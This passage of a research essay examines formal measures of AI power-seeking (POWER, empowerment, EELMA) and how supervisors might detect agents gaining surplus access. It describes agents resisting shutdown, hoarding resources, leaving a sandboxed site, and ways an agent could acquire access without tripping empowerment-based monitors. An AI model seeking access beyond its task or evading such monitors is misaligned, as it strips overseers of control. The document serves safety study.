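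Turner and Tadepalli call a decision rule *retargetable* if rearranging its settings can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. A rule that always steers into the ghost isn't retargetable, because no setting changes what it does. An agent that picks an ending at random meets their definition, and it survives two times in three because two of the three endings involve surviving. A tendency towards larger sets of outcomes is therefore poor evidence that an agent values having options.

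The result also depends on what training can redirect. In the adventure game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent starts with five possible actions. Suppose all of them except climbing down the ladder kill it. If training can make the agent prefer any first action, most settings lead to its death, because four of the five actions do. If training can redirect the agent between final outcomes, most settings have it climb down, because it can reach far more outcomes alive. Likewise, at the desk, taking the master key is one of three actions but leads to eight of the 11 endings.

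Turner and Tadepalli argue that outcomes are the more relevant case, because a useful training method must be able to teach many different tasks. They compare two methods on the same game. DQN, an early deep-learning method, explores too poorly to leave the first room, however the rewards are set. Go-Explore can find its way around the game, so changing the rewards can redirect it. They infer that more capable methods will be more retargetable and will produce stronger tendencies to keep options open, but they call this speculation.

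### When more POWER is a detour

One action can lead to more POWER than another yet be optimal for fewer goals. Turner and colleagues give an example in which an action leading to a POWER of 3/4 is optimal with probability only 1/3, while one leading to a POWER of 2/3 is optimal with probability 2/3.

An example with two key rings reproduces these figures. The small ring opens rooms A and B immediately. The large ring opens A, B and C, but only after a one-step wait. The three rooms have independent uniform rewards, and the agent earns no reward outside them. Because γ is very close to 1, the delay hardly affects POWER, which is about 2/3 with the small ring and about 3/4 with the large one.

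But an agent that knows its goal usually prefers the small ring, because its favourite room is A or B two times in three and the small ring gets it there sooner. It needs the large ring only when room C is best. C is then better than the alternative by 1/4 on average, whereas at γ = 0.99 the delay reduces the reward of agents that prefer A or B by about 1 percent. POWER is an average, so a few large gains outweigh many small losses. The probability of being optimal depends only on how many goals favour each ring.

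An agent that had to choose a key ring before learning its goal would take the large one, for the reason Kreps gave, but most agents that already know their goal would not. The two measures are more likely to agree at a fork where each branch leads to its own set of endings and one set contains a copy of the other. Turner and colleagues expect such forks to be fairly common when actions are irreversible. The choice between key rings is not such a fork, because both rings lead to rooms A and B.

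### Ranking positions without knowing the goal

The philosopher Christian Tarsney takes a more general approach in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (June 2025). He describes each position by the *lotteries* it offers, where a lottery assigns a probability to each final outcome. He then asks what an agent that maximises expected utility would choose if we knew almost nothing about its goals. He draws the agent's utility function at random from a probability distribution, which can take any form as long as it treats all outcomes alike, leaves some chance of every kind of goal, and gives zero probability to complete indifference.

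Tarsney defines four ways in which one position can give more power than another:

| Relation | What the more powerful position offers | What a random agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | All the lotteries of the other position, and more | Is more likely to choose it |
| Interiority | Lotteries that extend beyond the other position's in every direction | Chooses it with probability 1 |
| Permuted inclusion | The same as inclusion, once we relabel the outcomes | Is at least as likely to choose it |
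| Permuted interiority | The same as interiority, once we relabel the outcomes | Is more likely to choose it |

The master key beats the pass by inclusion but not by interiority, because an agent with the pass can already be in room A for certain, and no key can improve on that. The master key does beat by interiority a lift that takes the agent to one of the eight places at random. The lift offers a single lottery, which lies in the middle of those the master key offers. An agent with the key can raise the probability of whichever place it likes best, so every agent that prefers some of the places to others is better off with the key than with the lift.

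An agent would also accept some risk to improve its position in this way. Suppose it can either try to get the master key, with probability p of an outcome worth 0, or take the random lift. An agent that values one place at 1 and the rest at 0 expects 1/8 from the lift, so it will accept any risk below 7/8. An agent that values seven places at 1 and one at 0 expects 7/8 from the lift, so it will accept only a risk below 1/8. An agent that already has the pass and only wants room A will accept no risk.

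Relabelling lets us compare two positions when neither set of options contains the other. By permuted inclusion, a ring for rooms C, D and E offers more than a ring for A and B. Tarsney shows why this guarantees only that a random agent is at least as likely to choose the larger set as the smaller one. In his example there are three outcomes, and going up gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down offers a choice between the same lottery with the first two probabilities swapped and another lottery with probabilities of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. An agent that prefers the first outcome to the second goes up, and one that prefers the second goes down. The extra lottery appeals only to agents that would have gone down anyway, so a random agent is still equally likely to go up or down.

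Some familiar convergent goals fit these relations. Survival is superior by inclusion because an agent that survives could do nothing and get roughly the same result as if it had been destroyed. Money, energy and computing power would be superior by interiority if they raised the chance of success at every goal, though Tarsney considers this connection more tenuous than the one for survival. He also acknowledges that most real choices open some options and close others, so neither relation will rank them.

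Tarsney proves that no measure can rank every pair of positions and still predict what random agents choose under all the goal distributions he allows. His proof compares two kinds of limited control, which we can picture as lifts serving the eight places. In the first lift, the agent names one place to avoid, and the lift takes it to one of the other seven at random. In the second, the agent names a favourite, and the lift takes it there with probability 0.3 and to each of the other places with probability 0.1.

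| | Lift that avoids one place | Lift that favours one place |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility if one place is worth 0 and the rest 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Expected utility if one place is worth 1 and the rest 0 | 0.14 | 0.3 |
| POWER with independent uniform rewards | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Empowerment | 0.19 bits | 0.15 bits |

Agents that are easy to please prefer the first lift, and agents that are hard to please prefer the second. A goal distribution can put nearly all its weight on either kind and still satisfy the three conditions. A measure that ranks one lift higher is therefore wrong for one of these populations, and a measure that ranks them equally is wrong for both. POWER and empowerment rank the two lifts in opposite orders.

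The difficulty matters less for an agent that could bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. An agent with nearly any goal would prefer that much power to a weak position, even if it had to give up a lot to get it. Tarsney therefore thinks the theory is more predictive if future agents have a good chance at near-absolute power. It may predict little about agents in a world with many rivals, where seeking power is risky and means giving up other things, such as a quiet life.

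### From possible goals to trained ones

An agent acts on the goal it has, regardless of how else its rewards could have been arranged. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, also by Thorstad, illustrates this with a person who values helping an old lady across the street at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. There are 24 ways to assign those four values to the four acts, and a crime comes out best in 18 of them. This doesn't mean the person had a 75 percent chance of becoming a criminal, because upbringing doesn't shuffle values at random, and neither does training an AI system.

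Turner and colleagues partly concede this, noting that some arrangements may be more likely than others and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, though they add that doing so may be hard. Their theorems are best read as a starting point for someone who knows nothing about an agent's goals, to be revised using evidence about training. The revision can be large. Suppose that 90 percent of the time training produces the goal of being in room A, and otherwise it produces independent rewards for the eight places. If the master key costs very slightly more than the pass, the share of agents that prefer the key falls from about 75 percent to 7.5 percent, although the building is the same.

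But training can also push goals towards resources. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* describes an experiment by Langosco di Langosco and co-authors (2022), who trained an agent to open chests with keys. In new environments with plenty of keys, the agent collected keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad replies that this was a very simple system, and that any current language model can explain why hoarding the keys would be a mistake. Such an explanation is evidence that the model understands the task, but weaker evidence of what it would do partway through a long task. Thorstad himself distinguishes moral understanding from moral motivation when he objects that many of these theorems consider only agents that lack both.

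He also objects that the models combine great ability with the kind of simple motives that reinforcement learning describes. Tarsney avoids some of this criticism because his agents can have any utility function over final outcomes, including one that gives great weight to human welfare. They still have to maximise expected utility, which Tarsney calls a substantive assumption.

### Costs that agents care about

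Agents won't necessarily pursue something just because it would help with many goals. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* gives Thorstad himself as an example. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Omohundro's chess robot would rob the bank because chess is its only goal. Tarsney quotes a related criticism by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow. If we define power as the ability to pursue one's ends without incurring costs, then power is useful by definition, and we learn nothing interesting from its usefulness.

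Tarsney replies that results about free gains can still be informative, just as economists learn from models of games that repeat forever. If a free gain would make an agent strictly better off, the agent will also accept a small enough downside to get it. This answers the charge of triviality well, but it doesn't establish how large a downside the agent would accept. In the lift example, the largest acceptable risk was 7/8 for one goal and 1/8 for another. So to predict whether an agent would break a rule to get the master key, a supervisor needs to know how much the agent values both the rooms and the rule.

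An agent might also be averse to power-seeking itself. Tarsney suggests that if we know nothing about an agent, an aversion is no more likely than an attraction, so random agents may still lean towards power on balance. But developers don't choose between the two at random, and if they can reliably train an aversion, that assumption no longer holds. Tarsney leaves open whether they can.

### Keeping options and gathering resources

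Turner and colleagues prove theorems about keeping options open, which includes avoiding shutdown. They conjecture, but don't prove, that patient agents will also accumulate resources to the detriment of others. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* objects that keeping options open doesn't lead directly to accumulating resources at others' expense. It cites Gallow's argument that disempowering humanity could close off options, for example by leaving an agent with fewer others to interact with.

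An agent that could exchange keys at the desk later had little reason to take the master key early. The conjecture is therefore strongest for resources that may not be available later because someone else could use them up or withhold them. An agent that wants to keep its options open has a reason to take such a resource early.

Gathering resources can also reduce an agent's options. The agent in the bit universe takes energy to use it, and each bit it burns stays disordered. By the end it has improved the regions it values but can no longer bring about many of the states that were possible at the start. A monitor that checks only for growing option sets could miss this agent, even while it takes all of a region's resources.

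One agent can gain power without reducing another's. Tarsney describes friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any one of them could get any combination of toppings just by suggesting it, so each has absolute power over the pizza. When people want different things and won't defer, one person's power does limit another's. Turner and colleagues say that they don't yet formally understand when seeking POWER disempowers other agents. Their measure gives an agent the same POWER for holding the only master key as for holding one of a hundred copies, as long as it can reach the same places.

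## Whether more options help with a particular task

If gaining extra options takes no time or resources, they never lower the best result an agent can get, but they don't always raise it. Salge, Glackin and Polani's "AI Empowerment Hypothesis" holds that an agent that seeks empowerment before it has any task will behave in ways that are useful for a range of goals. Ji and colleagues proved a version of the hypothesis for worlds with finitely many states, and found conditions under which it fails. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, tested whether agents with higher empowerment earn more reward. Their agents were programs in which a language model chooses actions, such as clicking a link on a web page.

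### A guaranteed average reward

Suppose an agent has already learned a set of skills. Someone then draws a reward for every state at random and tells the agent the result, and the agent picks the skill that will earn the most. Ji and colleagues measure how well it does on average:

J = average over reward functions r of [max over skills z of Σ p(s | z) × r(s)], where the sum is over all states s

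Here p(s | z) is the discounted share of time that the agent spends in state s when it uses skill z. J resembles POWER, except that it includes the present state, draws rewards from a normal distribution and limits the agent to skills it already has. If I is the mutual information between the agent's skill and its future state, then

J ≥ I / (c√(2π)), with c ≈ 0.80

The proof uses natural logarithms to calculate I. If we measure I in bits instead, J is at least about 0.34 × I. This bound holds for any probabilities of choosing the skills, so if an agent's skills attain its potential empowerment, we can use that empowerment as I.

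The rewards must be independent and normally distributed with mean zero. The variance of the reward in state s is 1/b(s), where b is a reference distribution over the states. If b is uniform, every state's reward has the same variance, equal to the number of states. The agent must also be able to tell which of its skills is best for the rewards it faces.

In the building, each of the eight places has a reward with variance 8. If we count only the place where the agent ends, the results are:

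| | No key | Pass | Master key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | 0 bits | 1 bit | 3 bits |
| Average reward that the bound guarantees | 0 | 0.34 | 1.03 |
| Actual average reward, J | 0 | 1.60 | 4.03 |

The guarantee is well below the actual average because the proof gives something away at each step:

1. Whatever the rewards, the best skill earns at least as much as any one skill, and at least as much as a random choice among the skills. It therefore earns at least as much as the better of those two.
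2. Since rewards average zero, the better of the two earns half the average gap between them. For the pass this comes to 0.80, which is half of J.
3. The gap grows with the difference between the skill's future states and those of the random choice. High mutual information requires large differences, so a given amount of information guarantees a minimum gap. For the pass, this last step reduces the guarantee to 0.34.

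The guarantee also weakens as the number of outcomes grows. If an agent can reach any of K places with certainty, and there are no other places, the bound guarantees 43 percent of J when K is 2 but only 9 percent when K is 100. Ji and colleagues found the bound most informative when an agent has strong control over relatively few distinct outcomes.

The variance 1/b(s) was chosen so that dividing states more finely wouldn't change the result. If the landlord splits room B and each half gets half of the room's share of b, the variance of each half's reward doubles from 8 to 16. An agent that spends equal time in both halves then faces the same distribution of returns as before. But an agent that can choose the better half gains from the split, because that half's reward averages about 2.26, while the undivided room's averaged 0. This scaling therefore doesn't solve the problem of near-copies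 when the agent can choose among them.

The theorem covers only rewards that treat all places alike, so it doesn't conflict with the earlier result that the master key adds nothing when we know the task is to be in room A.

### More empowerment and a lower reward

Even when rewards treat all places alike, the state with more empowerment can have a lower J. Ji and colleagues compare two starting states, pictured here as lifts. One lift has two buttons, each of which always takes the agent to a different room. The other has three buttons. Each leads to its own room with probability 23/30 (about 77 percent) and to each of the other two rooms with probability 7/60.

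The two-button lift gives 1 bit of empowerment and the three-button lift gives 0.57, because with three buttons the agent's final room is weaker evidence of which button it pressed. But J is higher with three buttons (0.95) than with two (0.80), because the agent has a chance at a third room, which may be better than the other two.

However, Ji and colleagues set the variance of each reward to the number of rooms, so the rewards vary more in the three-room case. With a variance of 1 in both cases, the ranking by J reverses. The example still works if the buttons are slightly more reliable:

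| Lift | Empowerment | J, with variance equal to the number of rooms | J, with variance 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two buttons, always right | 1 bit | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| Three buttons, right 77% of the time | 0.57 bits | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| Three buttons, right 80% of the time | 0.66 bits | 1.03 | 0.59 |

In the last row, the agent has about a third less empowerment than with the two-button lift but a higher average reward on either scale. POWER with independent uniform rewards also ranks this lift higher, at 0.675 compared with 0.667. The bound is therefore a minimum that each state satisfies separately, and a supervisor can't use it to infer that the more empowered of two agents will do better.

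### Many futures with nearly the same value

The guarantee fails in continuous spaces because an agent can have any number of distinguishable futures very close together. Ji and colleagues consider K skills that each lead in one step to a different point inside a ball of radius ε. The future state gives γ log₂ K bits of information about the skill, which grows without limit as K increases. But if the reward is smooth, so that moving a distance d changes it by at most d, the returns from any two skills differ by at most 2γε, however many skills there are.

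For example, an agent might be able to stop at any of 1,024 points within a centimetre of a mark on the floor. With γ = 0.9, its skills carry 9 bits. If the reward changes by at most 1 per metre, the best and worst points differ in value by no more than 0.018. Similarly, a software agent that can set a file's timestamp to any millisecond of the day has millions of distinguishable futures, but few goals depend on which one it picks. Earlier researchers noticed that channel capacity can become infinite in continuous spaces and proposed remedies. Ji and colleagues add that high capacity may give no information about how well the agent can adapt to a new reward.

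The guarantee can also disappear in a finite world if rewards favour some states over others. Rewards may vary much less in some respects than in others, and the guarantee shrinks in proportion to the square root of the smallest variance. If the variance of the reward in one of the eight places is a hundredth of that in the rest, the guarantee falls to a tenth of its former value. If some difference between places never affects the reward, the guarantee is zero.

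An agent may still gain something when the guarantee is zero, but Ji and colleagues construct cases where it gains nothing. For any number of skills, they find rewards that vary only in ways the agent's choice of skill can't affect. Suppose all eight places in the building always give the same reward as each other, though nobody knows in advance how large it will be. An agent with the master key has 3 bits of empowerment, but J is exactly 0 because the agent gets the same reward wherever it goes.

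Real tasks usually favour some states strongly. A program that books flights needs control over its bookings, but control over the company's photo archive wouldn't improve them. Whether empowerment correlates with success in practice therefore depends on how closely the things an agent can control match the things its tasks reward.

### Estimating empowerment from transcripts

Song and colleagues wanted to evaluate agents without designing a task for every ability, so they developed EELMA (Estimating Empowerment of Language Model Agents), which uses transcripts of what agents did. Nobody can list every possible policy for an agent that reads and writes text, so EELMA estimates effective empowerment, which is how much information the actions an agent took carry about its future state.

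The method has four steps:

1. Choose a moment in a transcript. Record the agent's current state (such as the text of a web page), its action, and a state from later in the same run. The later state is a random number of steps ahead, with longer gaps less likely.
2. Turn each text into a list of numbers using an embedding model, which gives similar texts similar numbers.
3. Train small neural networks to recognise which later state followed, when the alternatives come from other runs. They learn to do this from the current state alone, and also from the current state and the action together.
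4. Subtract the matching score for the state alone from the score for the state and action, and average the differences.

If the networks have learned well, each difference approximates

log₂ [P(later state | current state, action) / P(later state | current state)]

If an agent with the master key picks a place at random, this gives 3 bits, as before, because knowing the agent's action raises the probability of the place where it ends up from 1/8 to 1.

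Song and colleagues also adapt a mathematical argument from Vivek Myers and co-authors for expecting high empowerment to go with high reward. They assume that rewards are spread evenly over states, that the agent can reach every state, and that the probability of its actions rises exponentially with the reward they bring. Any of these assumptions may fail for language models on ordinary websites, so the case for EELMA depends mainly on experiments.

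### Checking the estimates in two games

Song and colleagues first tested EELMA on two text games small enough that they could also calculate empowerment another way. In one, an agent moved around a 5 × 5 grid with boxes. The other was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves four disks between three rods without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. For comparison, they counted how often each action led to each later state. These counts are more direct than EELMA's estimates, but they come from the same transcripts, so they also contain sampling error.

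The two methods agreed well, with rank correlations between 0.80 and 0.94 across states. In the grid, empowerment was lowest when immovable boxes confined the agent to two squares, higher when it had a way out, and highest when it could move the boxes. Actions that changed something scored higher than invalid moves, such as walking into a box.

EELMA's estimates agreed less closely with direct counting when the wording varied. Song and colleagues had a small language model rephrase the observations, so that the same arrangement of disks could be described in many ways. EELMA's average hardly changed in the grid, from 0.149 to 0.155 bits. In the Tower of Hanoi, it fell from 0.223 to 0.025 bits, while direct counting on the original descriptions gave 0.295. This matters for software agents because real websites can present the same situation in many different words.

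In both games, agents with higher estimated empowerment tended to earn more reward. Removing chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it acts, lowered estimated empowerment from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi, although the games still allowed the same moves. Effective empowerment can therefore change with the agent's ability while its access stays the same, so a supervisor who sees the estimate rise can't assume that the agent has gained a new permission.

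### Websites and customer service

WebArena is a set of imitation websites on which agents carry out realistic tasks. Song and colleagues used four of its sites: a shop, the shop's administration panel, a discussion forum modelled on Reddit, and the software development site GitLab. They compared the estimates with discounted reward, which is higher when an agent succeeds in fewer steps. The 2025 version of the paper reports correlations between 0.83 and 0.94 for three OpenAI models on every site except the shop.

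These correlations are strong, but they come from very few models and depend on counting speed as part of success. On the forum, o3 completed 17 percent of its tasks and had an estimated empowerment of 0.39 bits, compared with 14 percent and 0.71 bits for GPT-4o, and 5 percent and 0.42 bits for GPT-4o-mini. The model that completed the most tasks therefore had the lowest estimate. GPT-4o earned the most discounted reward because its successful runs took about 14 steps, compared with 20 for o3.

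The relationship was flat in the shop:

| Model in the shop | Estimated empowerment | Discounted reward |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.50 bits | 0.070 |
| GPT-4o | 0.69 bits | 0.066 |
| o3 | 0.55 bits | 0.059 |

A typical task there was to find the price range of one brand of photo printer. Song and colleagues suggest that reasoning about prices may have been the main difficulty. The estimates were already fairly high, so the agents could probably reach the right pages, and more control wouldn't have helped them with the arithmetic. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it separately.

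The 2026 revision added Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, and pooled all 16 combinations of model and site. The rank correlation between empowerment and reward was then only 0.39. With 16 independent points, chance alone would produce a correlation at least that far from zero about 13 percent of the time. Empowerment still correlated with reward more strongly than the simpler measures Song and colleagues tried, such as the variety of pages visited (0.16) and the share of possible states covered (−0.04).

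Pooling lowers the correlation partly because websites differ in how much an agent can do on them. GPT-4o's estimate was 0.71 bits on the forum and 0.46 bits in the administration panel, yet it earned more reward in the panel. Comparing models' estimates on one site is therefore more reliable than comparing estimates across sites.

In 43 of its 106 forum runs, Qwen2.5-32B left the imitation site for outside addresses, most often the real Reddit. No other model did this even half as often. These visits inflated its empowerment estimate without helping with its tasks, so the score was misleading as a measure of ability. A supervisor looking for unneeded access would want to know about the visits, but could not tell from the score alone whether the agent had left the forum or made good use of it.

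Song and colleagues also compared three sizes of Qwen2.5 model on τ-bench, which tests how well agents handle customers' requests with tools such as a booking system. Models with higher empowerment earned higher reward in the airline tasks but lower reward in the retail tasks. All the models did very badly at retail, and the smaller ones tried a wider variety of invalid actions without completing more tasks. When different invalid actions produce different error messages, they lead to distinguishable futures, just as completed orders do, so an agent can get a high empowerment score by failing in many different ways. Across both types of task, the correlation between empowerment and reward is 0.71, but this is based on six points, and Song and colleagues treat it as purely descriptive.

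### The login study

The study closest to a supervisor's concerns used the shop's administration panel. WebArena normally logs the agent in automatically. Song and colleagues removed this feature, so the agent had to find a username and password on another page and enter them before doing its task.

GPT-4o with a memory of one previous step logged in successfully in 137 of 182 runs. It never succeeded in 20 runs without that memory, and GPT-4o-mini failed in all 182 of its runs. Song and colleagues then estimated the empowerment of each typing action in GPT-4o's runs. Averaged within each run first, valid entries scored 0.268 bits and invalid entries −0.094. Averaged over individual actions, the difference was larger:

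| What the agent typed | Number of valid entries | Average | Number of invalid entries | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Username | 458 | 0.448 bits | 22 | 0.170 bits |
| Password | 244 | 0.210 bits | 265 | −0.152 bits |
| Both | 702 | 0.365 bits | 287 | −0.127 bits |

Overall, the difference between valid and invalid entries was far larger than chance would explain. EELMA identified valid credentials even though Song and colleagues had not specified that logging in was important and the benchmark did not reward it. This is useful for monitoring because nobody can list in advance every action that might give an agent more control.

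Some of the empowerment estimates were negative, although empowerment itself can't be. Song and colleagues attribute this to limited data and approximation error. Valid usernames also scored about twice as high as valid passwords, although a username alone doesn't give access. There were 702 valid entries and 137 successful runs, so many of the entries probably didn't complete a login. The scores therefore seem to reflect progress towards logging in as well as the access itself.

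The agent in Song and colleagues' study had to log in to do its administrative task, and the instructions they print for WebArena gave the location of the credentials. The rise in empowerment shows that the agent gained this necessary access, although Song and colleagues present the study as a way to detect an agent "accessing more resources than intended".

The account may also have included permissions that a given task didn't need. For example, an agent that only had to look up a sales figure wouldn't have needed to change prices. But a single score for typing a password can't be split between the permissions the task needed and those it didn't. The study also didn't include runs in which the same login was unnecessary, so we don't know whether the score would have been different.

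The project aimed from the start to detect unintended gains. Song drew up the plan for it, MATS's *Scaling Empowerment Estimation of a Language Model Agent*, in a training programme for AI safety researchers. The plan gives the example of an agent that obtains higher system privileges. The agent's empowerment should rise because it can affect more future states, even if nobody has labelled such an action as a warning sign. The plan also included a later phase in which the researchers would train agents to be helpful while seeking less power.

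The 2026 revision of the paper still describes training with EELMA as future work. In an appendix on power-seeking, Song and colleagues write that high empowerment doesn't necessarily mean an agent is seeking power, and they propose EELMA as a preliminary screen. This is a more modest claim than saying EELMA can detect excess access, and the login study supports it better. They also acknowledge that more options don't always give more power, since one strong job offer can be worth more in a salary negotiation than several poor ones. Empowerment leaves out indirect power, such as influence over what people believe and decide.

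Even as a screen, EELMA may work differently with more capable agents. The WebArena results cover GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, o3 and Qwen2.5-32B, and the successful logins all came from GPT-4o. Much stronger models have come out since. Suppose an agent has one attempt to log in and enters the right password with probability p. An action's score depends on how much it changes the forecast of what happens next, so the right password scores log₂(1/p). That is 1 bit for an agent that succeeds half the time and 0 for one that never fails. An agent that succeeds 95 percent of the time would score 0.07 bits for the right password and 4.3 bits for a wrong one.

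An agent that reliably gets the access it wants could therefore do so without visibly raising its score. A supervisor could reduce this problem by including agents that don't log in when training the state-only part of the estimator on transcripts, so that a successful login still changes the forecast. The score would then compare the agent with others instead of estimating its own effective empowerment.

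## Separating surplus access from what the task needs

In the login study by Song and colleagues, the agent's estimated empowerment rose when it entered valid credentials, although its task required the login. A more accurate estimate would have had the same problem, because the missing information was about the task. The general argument has three premises:

1. An option measure with a fixed goal distribution depends only on the agent's state and on how the environment responds to its actions.
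2. An agent can be in the same state of the same environment under tasks that need different access.
3. How much of its access is surplus depends on what its task needs.

The amount of surplus therefore can't be calculated from the measure alone. In the lobby with the master key, an agent has 3 bits of empowerment and, with independent uniform rewards, a POWER of 8/9. Both values are the same whether its task is in room A, which leaves it with surplus access to six rooms, or in room E, which leaves it with none.

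The second premise is familiar in computer security. *SkillScope* (2026) examines agent skills, which are packages of instructions and code that an agent can load, and evaluates each one against the user's prompt. If the user wants only a local summary of risky changes to a program, the agent needs to inspect the changes and write a report. Anything else the skill does goes beyond that prompt, though a different prompt might call for it.

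Putting all the weight in the goal distribution on room A would make POWER reflect the task, but POWER would then be the same with either key. This would show that both keys are sufficient, but not that one of them opens more than the task needs. To find the surplus, we need to use the task to determine which keys are sufficient and a broader measure to compare how much they open.

Adding the instruction to the state description doesn't help by itself. "In the lobby with the master key, sent to room A" and "in the lobby with the master key, sent to room E" become different states, but the agent can reach the same eight places from both, so the measures still give them equal values.

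### Watching what the agent does

Even a complete record of an agent's behaviour may not show whether it had surplus access. Suppose the agent takes the master key and walks to room A. If its task was only to be in room A, it had surplus access to the other six rooms. If it also had to be ready to go to any other room when called, it needed access to all six, but the record would be identical if no call came.

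Even if we know an agent's whole policy, we don't know what its alternatives would have achieved. To judge whether it needed the master key, we have to know whether the desk had a pass and how well the pass worked. If the agent never tried the pass, we have no record of either.

The same behaviour can also fit different goals. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) discusses agents trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is normally at the right-hand end of the level. One agent trained only on those levels, and another trained on levels where the coin's position varied. In ordinary levels, both would run to the end and reach the coin. When researchers put the coin directly in front of them, the second agent no longer went to the end, but the first still did, so getting the coin had not been its reason for going there.

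### Subtracting the least access that would do

The principle of least privilege, which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder formulated in 1975, already refers to a task. As *SkillScope* quotes it, a program should use "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026), in *SysAdmin*, apply a similar idea to power-seeking, which they define as gaining resources, evading oversight or resisting termination "beyond what is necessary for the assigned tasks". They describe the gap between what an agent acquires and what it needed in words. With an option measure O, we can write it as

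surplus = O(agent's policy) − min O(π), where the minimum is over all policies π that succeed with probability at least q

Here O is the value of the measure once a policy has made its acquisitions, and q is the required success rate. For an agent in the lobby with the master key, whose task is to be in room A, the results are:

| Measure | With the master key | Least that is sufficient for room A | Surplus |
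|---|---|---|---|
| Number of places | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| Empowerment | 3 bits | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| POWER, with independent uniform rewards | 8/9 | 2/3 | 2/9 |

If the task is to be in room E, the surplus is 0 on every measure.

The surplus is the same whether we measure options held or options gained, because both policies start from the same place and the starting value cancels. Measured from the desk over two moves, taking the master key changes the agent's empowerment by 0 bits and taking the pass changes it by −2, so the surplus is still 2 bits. This resolves the earlier difficulty that an agent at the desk seems to gain nothing by taking the master key. The training penalty called attainable utility preservation compares an action with doing nothing. If we similarly compared each key with taking no key, even the pass would count as a gain of 1 bit.

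Unlike the usual argument about convergent goals, the formula gives an amount. Thorstad points out in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that the claim that many agents will pursue power doesn't establish how much they will pursue. For example, most people sometimes pursue money, far fewer would rob a bank for it, and very few seek permanent control over humanity.

Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, use a formula of similar shape. They score each action from 0 to 1 on six kinds of authority, such as changing data, reaching outside the environment, reading secrets and leaving changes that persist. For each kind, they take the highest score the agent reaches during the whole run. Then, separately for each kind,

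excess = max(authority used − authority sufficient for the task, 0)

An agent that only has to read a bug report and suggest a fix doesn't need to write to any file, so any write counts as excess.

Tu and Tu set a sufficient level of authority for each task in advance instead of searching for the least authority that any successful policy could use. This makes the calculation practical, since nobody could check every policy open to a software agent, but the result depends on the judgement of whoever sets the level. Their formula also counts only the authority an agent exercises, so an agent that holds the master key but enters only room A would have no excess on their measure, compared with 2 bits of surplus on the first measure.

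Keeping the kinds of authority separate prevents missing access from cancelling out unneeded access, as it can in any single total. Suppose the desk also has a pass for room D, and an agent with a task in room A takes that pass by mistake. The agent has 1 bit of empowerment, the same as it would have with the pass for A, so its surplus is 0 bits. Comparing the rooms one by one shows that the agent can enter D unnecessarily but can't enter A, where its task is.

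However, when access is compared room by room, there may be no single smallest set that is enough for the task. Suppose a task needs only room A, and the only two key rings available open A and B or A and C. Either ring is sufficient, and each opens a room the other doesn't. A supervisor who chose the first ring as the standard would count every agent with the second as having surplus access to room C. The reasonable course is to accept either ring or to decide which of B and C matters more.

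### Changing the task

In a second test, the building stays the same but the agent gets different tasks. If the agent takes keys because they are useful for its task, the keys it takes should change with the task. The table shows how often three kinds of agent would take the master key when all the keys are free.

| Task | Takes only what it needs | Picks at random among sufficient choices | Always takes the most access |
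|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the lobby | 0% | 33% | 100% |
| Be in room A | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Be in room E | 100% | 100% | 100% |

We can't distinguish the agents by giving them only the task in room E. Across all three tasks, the first two take the master key more often when they need it, and the third takes it whether or not it needs it. A small penalty for taking the master key would make the second agent behave like the first, because it would no longer be indifferent.

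Ward and colleagues keep the task fixed and change what causes the outcome. On their basic definition, an agent intends an outcome if another action would be just as good for the agent once that action was guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. In their example, a robot that has to fetch coffee gets the beans, operates the machine and resists attempts to switch it off, but it would skip any of these steps if somebody guaranteed the result. In the building, we could prop open the door to room A. An agent that wanted a key only to get into that room would then have no reason to take one.

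This test identifies what a key is for, not how much access the agent needs. An agent might take the master key only to reach room A, and stop taking it when the door is open, but still have 2 bits of surplus access because it could have used a pass instead.

An intervention can also change behaviour for reasons unrelated to the outcome. In one of Ward and colleagues' examples, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. A naive use of the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives, since its behaviour changed once that outcome was guaranteed. The added sentence more likely drew attention to what the text was about. Similarly, propping a door open might change an agent's behaviour because the agent treats the open door as a sign of a test.

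Changing the task works poorly for resources that help with nearly everything, which are the focus of arguments about instrumental convergence. An agent might need money for every task on a supervisor's list, so seeking money every time would prove little. The supervisor would have to vary the amount needed. If an agent raises 1,000 dollars both for a task that costs 10 dollars and for one that costs 1,000, it isn't adjusting the amount to what the task needs.

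### Access kept after the task

Once a task is over, the agent no longer needs access for it. If no other task needs that access, we can look for surplus without working out the least access that would have been enough.

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) gives a way to track this. Each agent has a baseline, which is the access it holds at rest. Every further grant has a power that depends on what the agent could change with it, in the way that the software platform GitHub ranks roles from Read to Admin. The agent's *extension* at any moment is the total power of the grants it holds above its baseline:

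extension = Σ power(grant), where the sum is over the grants the agent currently holds

If an agent returns everything when it finishes, its extension goes back to 0.

The total covers all the authority an agent holds, not each request separately, so an agent can't avoid the measure by asking for a little at a time. Suppose the desk sells a pass for each room, and an agent collects all seven. Its empowerment rises by 1 bit with the first pass, 0.58 with the second and only 0.19 with the seventh. An alarm set for any single gain above 1 bit would never go off, even though the agent ends up with the same 3 bits as a holder of the master key.

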